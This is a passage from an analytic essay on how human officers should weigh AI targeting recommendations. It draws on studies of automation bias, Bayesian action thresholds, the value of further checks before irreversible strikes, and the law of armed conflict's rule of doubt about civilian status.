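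A recommendation can also change a decision without persuading the decision-maker that it is correct. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the person making it, presumably because a judge who followed it can share the blame. An officer may follow a targeting system for the same reason, so his approval is weak evidence that he believed the output.

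Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other fields. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who often overrode hiring recommendations hired worse employees. Abaluck and others found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder. But Finkelstein and others found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

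Reviewers have caught errors in at least one real setting. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The screeners see a risk score, and a technical fault had led the software to miscalculate some scores. They were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The caller's account and other information about the family probably helped them. The study doesn't show that they would notice subtler errors, such as those a bad model makes with correct data.

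Radiologists have done less well with AI predictions. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), ran an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's history. According to Angelova and colleagues, the predictions made correct decisions more likely on average only when the radiologists also had the patient's history. Amin and colleagues add that in some circumstances the predictions made diagnoses worse. Agarwal's team attributed the poor results to radiologists giving the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement and ignoring the correlation between the two.

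The people who improved on an algorithm in these studies seem to have had relevant facts that it lacked or had wrong. But the weaker bail judges also had extra facts, and used them badly. A unit therefore needs to audit each officer's overrides to learn whether they improve on the algorithm.

### How reviewers misjudge the evidence

Laboratory experiments help explain why overrides go wrong. Reviewers can trust the system too much or too little, and the same person may do both in different cases.

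Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues argue in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* that people who over-rely on AI advice commit the base-rate fallacy by treating the system's reliability as the probability that its answer is correct. Earlier psychological research found that people who learn that a piece of evidence is unreliable become less confident but don't return to the base rate. If the officer learned that the roadside sensor was broken, he should lower his estimate from 0.90 all the way back to 0.68.

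Mikhaylova and colleagues therefore suggest software that asks users for a probability before showing the AI's answer, then calculates the posterior probability. Asking users how confident they feel isn't the same, because people tend to answer by judging how good the evidence looks. So far, Mikhaylova and colleagues have proposed a prototype but reported no results.

People may react in the opposite way when an AI accuses someone of lying. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account came with a rating from a fictitious lie-detection AI, on a scale from −50 for a certain lie to +50 for certain truth. The AI was right 89 per cent of the time for some participants and 54 per cent of the time for others. When the AI rated an account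 as a lie, participants rated it on average 19 points further towards truth than the AI did. When the AI rated an account as true, participants rated it only 5 points further towards a lie. The gap between participants' ratings and the AI's accusations grew as the AI became more confident.

Part of that growth comes from how Loconte and colleagues measured disagreement. Someone who ignored the AI and rated every account +10 would be 15 points away from an accusation at −5 and 55 points from a more confident one at −45. The loss of accuracy is more convincing. The better AI scored a true account higher than a lie 90 per cent of the time, but its users' own ratings did so only 76 per cent of the time.

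Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest, overrate their own ability to detect lies, and dislike the social consequences of accusing someone. A "military" output is also an accusation, with much worse consequences than being called a liar. The officer's reluctance to accuse may therefore lower his estimate of how likely the system is to be right, when it should affect only how sure he must be before acting.

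One might hope that people would at least be better at spotting AI errors on unfamiliar inputs. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this with online workers on three tasks. Two involved predicting whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release, using different datasets, and the third involved guessing people's professions from short biographies. Half the cases resembled the AI's training data and half did not, for example because the defendants were younger. The percentages of correct answers by people and AI working separately were:

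| Task | People, familiar cases | AI, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants (ICPSR data) | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Defendants (COMPAS data) | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Professions | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

People who had the AI's help did worse than the AI alone on familiar cases in all three tasks. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases, but they never did significantly better than the AI. In the defendant tasks, the gap narrowed mainly because the AI did worse on unfamiliar cases. People were less likely to accept its wrong predictions about unfamiliar defendants. In the profession task, however, they agreed with the AI more often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones.

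An unfamiliar input is therefore a reason for the reviewer to trust the system less, but not to trust himself more. On the unfamiliar ICPSR cases, people and AI were about equally accurate, so if their errors were independent, each would have been right in about half of their disagreements. Liu and colleagues also let some participants change the inputs and see how the AI's prediction changed. These participants found the AI more useful but performed no better, and in the defendant tasks they were more likely to fixate on age and race.

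### Should the AI's judgement replace the reviewer's?

If most reviewers handle evidence badly, perhaps they should stop weighing it. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has argued that the judgement of an epistemic authority, someone much better placed to know the truth, should replace your own reasons rather than be added to them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this view AI preemptionism when it is applied to AI systems. Its main support is the track-record argument, which holds that if the AI is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by always adopting its answer. On this argument, mixing in your own reasons can only lower your accuracy towards what it would be without the AI.

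Lange rejects this view because even an excellent authority may have missed something the user knows. Omissions by AI systems are harder to catch, because the systems' success encourages users to assume they have considered everything, and because they show no hesitation that might warn of a mistake. Many also give no reasons. A doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained diagnosis has no basis for noticing that it is wrong, and over time may lose the skill to do so.

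Lange instead defends a "total evidence" view, on which the AI's output is one strong reason among others. The user should defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, but withhold or reconsider that deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the system's validated domain.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
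- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Lange thinks that few current systems are reliable and transparent enough to deserve the default.

The four exceptions largely overlap with the envelope, the record of surprises, independent sources and broken legs. But the user can apply the rule only to decide whether to defer, and he needs Bayes' rule to work out how much to revise his belief. For example, the officer's roadside sensor could have disagreed with the system but been far too unreliable to overturn its output.

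The track-record argument also has a gap, because it works only for people who weigh evidence badly. Someone who weighed all the evidence correctly would never, on average, lose accuracy by including their own reasons. The bail study suggests that most people do weigh evidence badly, and that most judges would do better to follow the algorithm, though the best tenth would do worse.

Software can't easily sort good overrides from bad ones in advance. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses programs that assign each case to either the person or the AI. Such a program must identify where each is the better judge, which it generally can't do when the person relies on information the program can't observe. For example, a program that receives no information from the checkpoint can't identify that the officer's judgment is better today.

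They also cite a proof by Peng and others that no fixed rule for combining two calibrated predictions, apart from trivial ones, can guarantee that the combination is never less accurate than the worse of the two. Combining them well requires knowing how the two behave together, and a record of surprises supplies part of that information.

A more basic problem with preemptionism, for the officer, is that it settles only which verdict is more likely to be right. Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time and a reviewer 70 per cent, on a yes/no question with independent errors and neither answer favoured. If they disagree, the AI is still more likely to be right, so on both views the reviewer should accept its answer. But the disagreement lowers the probability that the AI is right from 90 to 79 per cent, whereas agreement would raise it to 95. A reviewer who has replaced his own judgement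 with the AI's will report 90 per cent in both cases. That does no harm if he only has to choose the likelier answer, but it can lead him to approve an irreversible act when 79 per cent is too low to justify it.

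## Setting the probability required before an irreversible act

The officer puts the probability that the system is right at 0.90. Whether that is enough for a strike depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Let C be the cost of acting on an incorrect output, and B the cost of failing to act on a correct one. If the output is correct with probability p, the expected losses are:

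- (1 − p) × C for acting on it
- p × B for not acting on it

Acting has the lower expected loss when (1 − p)C is less than pB. Rearranging this gives the action threshold:

p > C / (C + B)

In odds form, one should act only if the odds that the output is correct are higher than C to B.

Suppose the officer's commanders consider it 20 times as bad to strike a civilian vehicle as to let a military one go. Then C is 20, B is 1, and the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.952. The probability that the vehicle is military is 0.90, which is below the threshold. Striking has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2.0, and holding fire has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The system is probably right, but the officer should still override it because holding fire has the lower expected loss.

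Doctors have the same problem when deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Pauker and Kassirer described a treatment threshold in 1975 and developed the idea in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula, with H in place of C. The formula fits what doctors do at the extremes. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria, which can kill quickly, even when it isn't very probable, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

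Both quantities are differences between acting and not acting. B is how much worse it is to hold fire than to strike when the vehicle is military, so it includes the harm to any bystanders the strike would kill. With enough bystanders nearby, B falls to zero or below, and the strike would not be worthwhile even if it were certain that the vehicle was military.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same thing in both the probability and the consequences. The officer could easily do this, because fighters who drive away may never attack anyone. That possibility belongs in B. If one in ten such escapes leads to an attack, and an attack kills four people on average, then letting a military vehicle go leads to 0.4 deaths on average. An officer who also lowered p because these fighters might be harmless would be counting that possibility twice.

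### Overrides that prove unnecessary

If the officer holds fire on 100 vehicles like this one, about 90 of them will turn out to be military. Missing those 90 is a loss of 90 units, but striking all 100 would have meant a loss of 200, because ten of the strikes would have hit civilians. He can't tell in advance which ten are civilian, so he has to hold fire on all 100, even though anyone who judges him by results will conclude that he was wrong nine times out of ten.

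People find it hard to judge such decisions fairly. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to students and told them how each had turned out. The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, yet they rated the same decision more highly when it ended well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first of Baron and Hershey's five experiments with 692 people instead of 20 and found the effect again.

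An AI recommendation on file may make the judgement harsher. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,300 people, which suggested that people consider a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. An officer whose override lets fighters escape can expect similar treatment. However, Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were less inclined to hold the radiologist liable when they knew the AI's error rates.

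The officer should therefore write down his probability, the relative harm of the two possible errors and the threshold when he decides. An investigator can then check whether the evidence supported 0.90 and whether his commanders had set the ratio of 20 to 1. The outcome of a single case is almost no evidence on either question, but the outcomes of many cases can help show whether his probabilities were accurate. If 98 of the 100 vehicles had proved military, his estimates would have been too low, and striking all of them would have led to 40 units of harm, while striking none would have led to 98.

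### When the costs favour the system

The threshold favours whichever act does less harm if it proves mistaken, whether a person or the system recommends it. Suppose the system reports that the vehicle is civilian and recommends holding fire, while the officer thinks it is military and wants to strike. If the evidence gives the system only a 30 per cent chance of being right, striking has an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6, and holding fire has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The officer should therefore hold fire even though the system is probably wrong. For a recommendation to hold fire, the two costs change places in the formula, so the system needs only a 1/21 chance of being right, or just under 5 per cent.

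The same asymmetry appears in diagnosis. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) considers an expert for whom missing a disease is worse than diagnosing one that isn't there. This expert is more willing to accept contradictory advice from an AI when it suggests disease than when it rules disease out. Two of the AI advisers in the study increased the expert's errors, by 17.6 and 41.4 per cent. The first was more valuable because almost all its errors were diagnoses of disease in healthy patients, while the second also led the expert to miss some real disease.

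When doing nothing is the more dangerous mistake, the threshold can be very low. Suppose a radar system reports a missile heading for a base, and the operator thinks it is a stray drone. If failing to shoot at a real missile would be ten times as bad as a wrongful shot, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the operator should shoot even if he is 85 per cent sure the system is wrong. But if the object might be an airliner with 200 people aboard, and the base holds 20, a wrongful shot would be ten times as bad as failing to shoot, and the threshold is about 0.91.

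An AI system that recommends an act instead of reporting a probability has in effect applied its own cost ratio, and may have applied it badly. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small language models on decisions with stated costs. One case concerned a student who had passed none of his courses. Unnecessary support had a cost of 100, and failing to support a student who then dropped out had a cost of 1,000, so the threshold was again about 0.09. When prompted only for a probability and a decision, each model contradicted the probability it had just given in between a quarter and a half of its decisions. Adding the costs to the prompt also shifted the probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond random variation, although the evidence was the same.

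In a second test, half the cases lacked one or both costs, so no decision was justified in those cases. With the same kind of prompt, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, only 11 to 43 per cent of the time. Training greatly reduced all these errors, and Yamin and colleagues cite evidence that the largest models are fairly coherent without such training. Still, the officer is safer if he gets a probability from the system and applies the threshold himself.

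### What irreversibility adds

The ratio of 20 to 1 already accounts for the fact that deaths are permanent. Irreversibility gives the officer a further reason to hold fire when he could learn more by waiting. If he waits and finds that the vehicle is military, he may still be able to strike it, but he can't undo a strike after learning that the vehicle was civilian.

Economists worked out the value of keeping such an option open by thinking about land. The founding paper is Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a government can preserve a forest or clear it for farming. It knows roughly what the farmland would yield but not what the forest is worth, and it can't restore the forest once it's cleared. Fisher explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that analysts, himself included,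 used to replace the unknown future value with its average and then compare the two uses.

That comparison leaves out that the government could wait, find out how valuable the forest is, and then choose the better use. On average, choosing after learning the facts gives a result at least as good as choosing beforehand based on averages, and the difference between the two results is the option value. Fisher notes that this value does not depend on a dislike of risk. It is zero if waiting brings no information that could change the decision.

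Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of governments that postpone controls on greenhouse gases until the science improves, while warming continues. Similarly, if fighters escape and kill people, those deaths are as irreversible as deaths from a wrongful strike. The officer can't assume that only a strike is irreversible, and has to compare what he would learn by waiting with what might happen meanwhile.

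Suppose a second drone could take a closer look at the vehicle. Among outputs like this one, a closer look confirms 90 per cent of those that are correct and 10 per cent of those that are incorrect, and its errors are independent of the earlier evidence. For 100 such vehicles:

| | Closer look confirms | Closer look doesn't confirm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle military | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Vehicle civilian | 1 | 9 | 10 |
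| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

If the closer look confirms the output, the probability rises to 81/82, or 0.988, and the officer strikes. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.50 and he holds fire. Over the 100 vehicles, he would strike one civilian vehicle, for a loss of 20, and let nine military ones go, for a loss of 9. His expected loss is 0.29 per vehicle, compared with 0.90 for holding fire without a closer look. The closer look therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.61 per vehicle, before counting any loss from delay.

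The vehicle might escape before the second drone arrives, but that is no reason to skip the check in this case, because without it the officer would let the vehicle go anyway. By checking, he gives up only whatever the drone could have been doing elsewhere.

A check has no value for the decision if neither result would change it. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* therefore gives doctors two thresholds. Below the lower one they should withhold treatment without testing, above the upper one they should treat without testing, and in between they should test. If the closer look has no downside, its thresholds are 0.69 and 0.994. Below 0.69, even a confirmation would leave the officer's probability under the required 0.952, and above 0.994, even a failure to confirm would leave it over 0.952.

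The roadside sensor from earlier would have failed this test on its own, because its response could raise the officer's probability only from 0.68 to 0.90. The closer look alone would also have fallen just short. Together they can raise the probability past 0.952, so the sensor was worth consulting given that a closer look was also available. A weak second check would not have been enough. If the closer look confirmed 60 per cent of correct outputs and 40 per cent of incorrect ones, a confirmation would raise 0.90 only to 0.93.

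The upper threshold shows what irreversibility adds to the size of the cost. Suppose the officer's probability were 0.97, which is above 0.952. Striking at once would have an expected loss of 0.6. Waiting for the closer look, and striking only if it confirmed the output, would reduce that to about 0.16, provided that the vehicle was still there. The probability he needs to justify striking without waiting therefore depends on how likely the vehicle is to escape in the meantime:

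| Chance that the vehicle escapes during the check | Probability needed to strike at once |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.994 |
| 20% | 0.985 |
| 50% | 0.972 |
| 100% | 0.952 |

At 0.97, he should wait unless the chance of escape is above about 54 per cent. The formula C/(C + B) is correct only when there is nothing more to learn or no time to learn it.

He may also have a more reversible option. Soldiers could stop the vehicle at the next checkpoint, which would delay an innocent family by an hour and badly frighten them. If a wrongful stop is a tenth as bad as letting fighters go, and stopping the vehicle works as well as striking it, the threshold for a stop is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. Danger to the soldiers would raise that threshold, but it could rise a lot and still be below the 0.90 required for a strike.

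The option value is not always this large. The OECD chapter describes a study by Bulte and others of forests in Costa Rica, where uncertainty justified preserving more forest but mattered considerably less than how the forest was valued. The officer gains so much from waiting because his check is reliable and the mistake it prevents is so serious.

### Doubt about the calculation itself

Suppose the second drone is unavailable, but a second roadside sensor, with errors independent of the first, has also responded to the vehicle. If the officer's analysis is sound, the probability that the system is right is then 0.97. If the vehicle is also about to disappear and nothing else can be learned, this probability is above the threshold and he should strike.

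In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) raised this problem about scientific estimates of catastrophic risks, such as the risk that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. They imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

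They point out that the same doubt lowers very high probabilities. The officer can combine the cases of a sound and a flawed analysis just as he combined inputs inside and outside the envelope. If the analysis has a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, and the system is then as likely to be wrong as right, his probability is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.947. That is just below 0.952, so he should hold fire after all. He could strike only if he put the chance of a flaw below about 3.7 per cent. The same correction lowers 0.90 only to 0.88, and he should hold fire at either figure. Ord and colleagues likewise say that the doubt matters little for moderate probabilities.

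Five per cent is not a pessimistic figure. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail. The officer's theory is Bayes' rule, and he can be almost certain of it. His model includes several assumptions that could be wrong, for example that the two sensors err independently and that the 40 audited surprises resemble this one. If he is 96 per cent sure of the model and 99 per cent sure of the calculations, the chance that everything is sound is about 95 per cent. Ord and colleagues illustrate how common slips are with hospital studies that imply a wrong dose in 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations, and with a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 per cent of statistical results contained errors. The officer should leave out of the five per cent any flaw he has already allowed for,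 such as the chance that the vehicle lies outside the validated envelope.

The officer's estimate of 5 per cent is a guess, and people in his profession tend to be too sure of their guesses. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials, most of them from NATO countries and their partners. Statements they considered 90 per cent likely were true only 57 per cent of the time, and statements they considered 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time. Two minutes of training reduced the overconfidence significantly. The judgements were quick answers to survey questions, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. They therefore don't measure how well officials judge real operations, but an officer who feels 95 per cent sure of his analysis is making the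 same kind of quick judgement.

Doubt of this kind also limits how confident he can become. With a 5 per cent chance of a flaw, his probability can't exceed 0.975, even if the analysis gives the system a 100 per cent chance of being right. More evidence fed through the same analysis won't raise that limit. He needs someone to check the analysis or reach the same conclusion independently. Ord and colleagues observe that a second, independent argument shrinks the doubt, because both would have to be flawed. If a second analysis cut the chance of a flaw from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, his 0.97 would fall only to 0.965, which is enough.

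### Choosing the cost ratio

So far the 20 to 1 ratio has come from the officer's commanders, and a sceptic could call it arbitrary. Medicine hasn't solved this problem either. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that there is no agreed way to set the treatment threshold, and that it varies with how individual clinicians and patients weigh risks and benefits. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that doctors rarely use the model because its thresholds differ so much from those they use in practice.

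The officer can't avoid the problem by refusing to choose a ratio. If he strikes at 0.90, he is treating a wrongful strike as no more than nine times as bad as a missed target, whether or not he has thought about it. Stating the ratio at least lets other people disagree with it. Nor does he need to know it precisely:

| Cost of wrongful strike to cost of missed target | Action threshold | Decision at 0.90 |
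|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.091 | Strike |
| 1 to 1 | 0.500 | Strike |
| 5 to 1 | 0.833 | Strike |
| 9 to 1 | 0.900 | Either |
| 20 to 1 | 0.952 | Hold fire |
| 100 to 1 | 0.990 | Hold fire |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 | Hold fire |

Commanders who disagree about whether the ratio is 15 or 500 would still make the same decision about this vehicle. Their disagreement would matter if one of them thought the ratio was 5. The officer's probability is also uncertain, but given the rest of his evidence, it would reach 0.952 only if the system had been right in about 97 per cent of its surprising outputs outside the validated envelope, compared with 80 per cent inside it.

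Part of the ratio is factual. If a wrongful strike kills four civilians on average, and letting a military vehicle go leads to 0.4 deaths on average, then the ratio counting deaths alone is 10 to 1, and the threshold is 0.909. The other part is a value judgement, in this case that killing civilians is twice as bad as failing to prevent the same number of deaths. Djulbegovic and colleagues similarly separate the two by adding a factor for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. The officer's unit can collect data on the factual part, but law and moral philosophy restrict what it may decide about the value judgement.

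Some people will refuse to put a finite figure on the harm of a wrongful killing. Their probability threshold is then 1, and since no evidence gives certainty, they would never approve a strike. This position is consistent, but it means accepting any number of deaths from attacks that strikes could have prevented.

Others will object that the probabilities are too rough to calculate with. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle was lost, argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested. People still have to use them when they can't avoid a choice, because doing nothing is one of the options. If the officer waits for better numbers until the vehicle has gone, he will have chosen to hold fire.

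### The people whom caution fails to protect

Repeatedly refusing to strike will lead to deaths, even though a single refusal seems safe because it will probably lead to none. Suppose the unit meets 1,000 vehicles like this one, each with a 0.90 probability of being military. If it strikes them all, it will hit about 100 civilian vehicles and kill about 400 civilians. If it holds fire every time, about 900 military vehicles will drive away and, at 0.4 deaths each, about 360 people will die in later attacks.

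Repeating the decision 1,000 times does not change the threshold, because it multiplies both losses by 1,000, but it does show how close the decision is. If all deaths count equally, holding fire saves only 40 lives over the 1,000 decisions, so it is only narrowly justified at 0.90. Most of the argument for it comes from the judgement that killing is twice as bad as failing to prevent a death. If one escape in four led to an attack, instead of one in ten, the ratio would fall to 8 to 1 even with the doubled weight, and the officer should strike.

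The unit therefore needs to record how many escapes lead to attacks. A steady policy can also change how much harm refusals and wrongful strikes do. Fighters who learn that the unit never strikes a certain kind of vehicle will start to use it, so each refusal to strike will do more harm. Wrongful strikes may drive local people to join the fighters, which adds to the harm of each one.

In the example, better checks save far more lives than any change in the ratio. If the unit took the closer look at all 1,000 vehicles and struck only those it confirmed, it would hit 10 civilian vehicles and let 90 military ones go. About 76 people would die, compared with 360 if it always held fire and 400 if it always struck.

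## What law and moral philosophy require before lethal force

Totals like these assume that an officer may trade a wrongful killing against deaths prevented, at 20 to 1 or some other rate. Suppose the vehicle, if it is military, carries a bomb that would kill 200 people, while a wrongful strike would kill four civilians, whose deaths count double. Under the threshold formula, the officer should fire if the probability that the vehicle is military exceeds 8/208, or about 0.04. An officer who was 95 per cent sure that the vehicle held a family should therefore fire on it. Most people would find that monstrous, and the law of armed conflict seems to forbid it.

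### What counts as doubt

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I (1977), which added to the Geneva Conventions' rules for wars between states. More than 170 states have joined it, but the United States has not. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Under Article 52(3), an attacker who is in doubt must also presume that objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, are not being used for military action.

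Article 52(3) doesn't cover means of transport, because these don't serve only civilians, as Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, point out in *2023 DoD Manual Revision – The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (2023) on the academy's blog Articles of War. The officer's vehicle therefore gets no presumption of its own, but Article 50(1) protects the people inside it. That protection is less secure in a war against an armed group. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its definition *Civilian person*, applies the rule of doubt to international conflicts, and Nasu and Watts consider it unsettled whether unwritten customary law contains the rule.

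If the slightest doubt were enough to trigger Article 50(1), the required probability would be 1 and nobody could attack. States have read "doubt" more narrowly. Britain limits the rule to "substantial doubt". Under Norway's military manual, the degree of doubt is weighed against the consequences of not attacking, which is close to the comparison of harms in the threshold formula. Under Denmark's and Australia's manuals, the person gets the benefit of the doubt. Bill Boothby, a writer on the law of targeting whom Nasu and Watts quote, thinks an object's dubious character may well justify attacking it when the danger is a surprise attack. His view and Norway's both let the required certainty fall as the danger rises, and neither clearly rules out a threshold as low as 0.04.

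Nasu and Watts hold that the rule of doubt applies only when the indications are mixed. A surprising recommendation to strike is a mixed indication almost by definition, since the officer sees a civilian vehicle and the system classifies it as military. On their reading, then, the rule applies until the officer has enough evidence to resolve the doubt.

The 2015 edition of the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual rejected any presumption of civilian status, on the grounds that it would demand more certainty than combat allows and would encourage fighters to hide among civilians. A July 2023 revision reversed this, and commanders must now presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective.

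In *2023 DoD Manual Revision – What's In a Presumption?*, Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army intelligence officer, suspects that careful commanders always worked this way. He is more concerned that nobody has said how much information is needed to overcome the presumption that a target is civilian. Telling a jury to presume innocence means little unless someone also tells it how much the prosecution must prove. The manual requires an "honest and genuine belief", formed in good faith, that the target is military. It rules out "mere speculation" as a basis for that belief, but also rejects any "fixed standard of evidence or proof".

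Under the manual, what is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. The officer's decision already includes these factors. Time and resources determine whether he can take a closer look, the risk to civilians belongs in C, and the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage belong in B. The manual doesn't specify how much of one factor offsets another.

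Corn also asks whether a commander breaks the law if he honestly believes something that no reasonable commander would believe. This could describe an officer who sincerely mistakes the supplier's figure of 95 per cent accuracy for the probability that this vehicle is military, which is the base-rate fallacy.

Caroline Krass, then general counsel of the Department of Defense, said in the department's announcement that the revision gave greater clarity, but Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, thought it created confusion about implementation. A lawyer who had worked under the old guidance objected in *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* that doubt almost always exists in targeting. An adviser who tells a commander to presume civilian status in case of doubt must therefore be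 able to say how much certainty is enough.

### No number has legal standing

US rules of engagement have required "positive identification", meaning reasonable certainty that a target is a legitimate military one. In the *Galić* case (2003), the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether it was reasonable for someone in the attacker's circumstances, with the attacker's information, to believe that the person was a combatant. An expert manual on air and missile warfare uses the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" that a doubtful object is a military objective. "Reasonable certainty" sounds stricter than "reasonable grounds", but lawyers disagree about how much stricter. Neither the treaty, the manual nor the case law gives a probability for any of these phrases. Two officers who both put the probability that a target is legitimate at 90 per cent could therefore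 disagree about whether they may strike, if one takes "reasonable certainty" to mean 85 per cent and the other 95 per cent.

Some scholars have tried to be more exact. Corn proposed in earlier work that the amount of information needed should vary with the operational context, and critics replied that "reasonable" was as precise as the law could get. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose a numerical threshold for cyber weapons that choose their own targets. They score human control over a weapon from 0 to 1, based on how well its operators can understand, predict, stop and audit it and how much time they have to intervene. The minimum acceptable score rises with the probability that the target is civilian. In their example, the minimum is 0.875 at 85 per cent probability and 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian.

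Nayak and colleagues call their weights illustrative. Their example also assumes that military advantage must be at least 15 times the harm, a figure they note no court has adopted. Even if a court did, the officer couldn't use the score as his threshold for acting, because the score measures control over a weapon and not the probability that a target is military.

The same is true of the officer's own 0.952. It can make his decisions consistent and open to criticism, but he couldn't defend a strike in court merely by showing that his probability was 0.96. A court would ask whether his belief was reasonable, and so whether he had good grounds for the numbers in his calculation.

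### Verifying the target and calling off the attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. Queguiner, writing for the ICRC's journal, treats the article as the main source of an attacker's duty to take precautions and discusses how the word "feasible" limits that duty. States usually understand "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones.

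Under Article 57, the officer must use the second drone to take a closer look if that is feasible. In the expected-loss calculation, the look was worth taking because it prevented more harm than it caused. An officer at 0.97 who has a drone overhead and a vehicle that can't escape may not strike without checking just because 0.97 is above 0.952. But if there is a good chance that the vehicle will escape during the check, he can argue that the check isn't feasible. The law doesn't specify how high that chance must be, whereas in the calculation the threshold was about 54 per cent.

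The article also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Suppose the closer look has raised the officer's probability that the target is military to 0.988, and he has fired. While he can still steer the missile away, soldiers at the checkpoint call to say they searched this vehicle and found a family. Their report has a likelihood ratio of 1/90, so it lowers the odds from 81:1 to 0.9:1, or a probability of about 0.47.

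The evidence is almost evenly balanced, so it has hardly "become apparent" that the vehicle is civilian. Read literally, the law might not require the officer to cancel the attack, although nobody would think he could start one with a 0.47 probability that the vehicle is military. It is more sensible to read the rule of doubt as binding him for as long as he can prevent the harm. The expected losses support this reading, since they are 0.53 × 20 = 10.6 if he lets the missile continue and 0.47 if he diverts it.

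The Protocol lets an attacker weigh harm to civilians against military advantage only when the target is military. The attack is unlawful if the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage. No advantage permits him to aim at civilians. The natural way to combine these rules is to require the officer to have a reasonable belief that the vehicle is military before he weighs the harm to civilians. In the bomb case, a probability of 0.05 is too low to support that belief, so he may not attack, whatever the expected benefit.

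### How certain one must be to kill

Philosophers disagree about whether that first stage has a moral basis of its own or is only a safeguard against bad arithmetic. Someone who thinks it is only a safeguard can argue from three premises:

- Every outcome, including a wrongful killing, is bad to some finite degree.
- When the outcome is uncertain, an act is as bad as the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
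- One ought to choose the less bad act.

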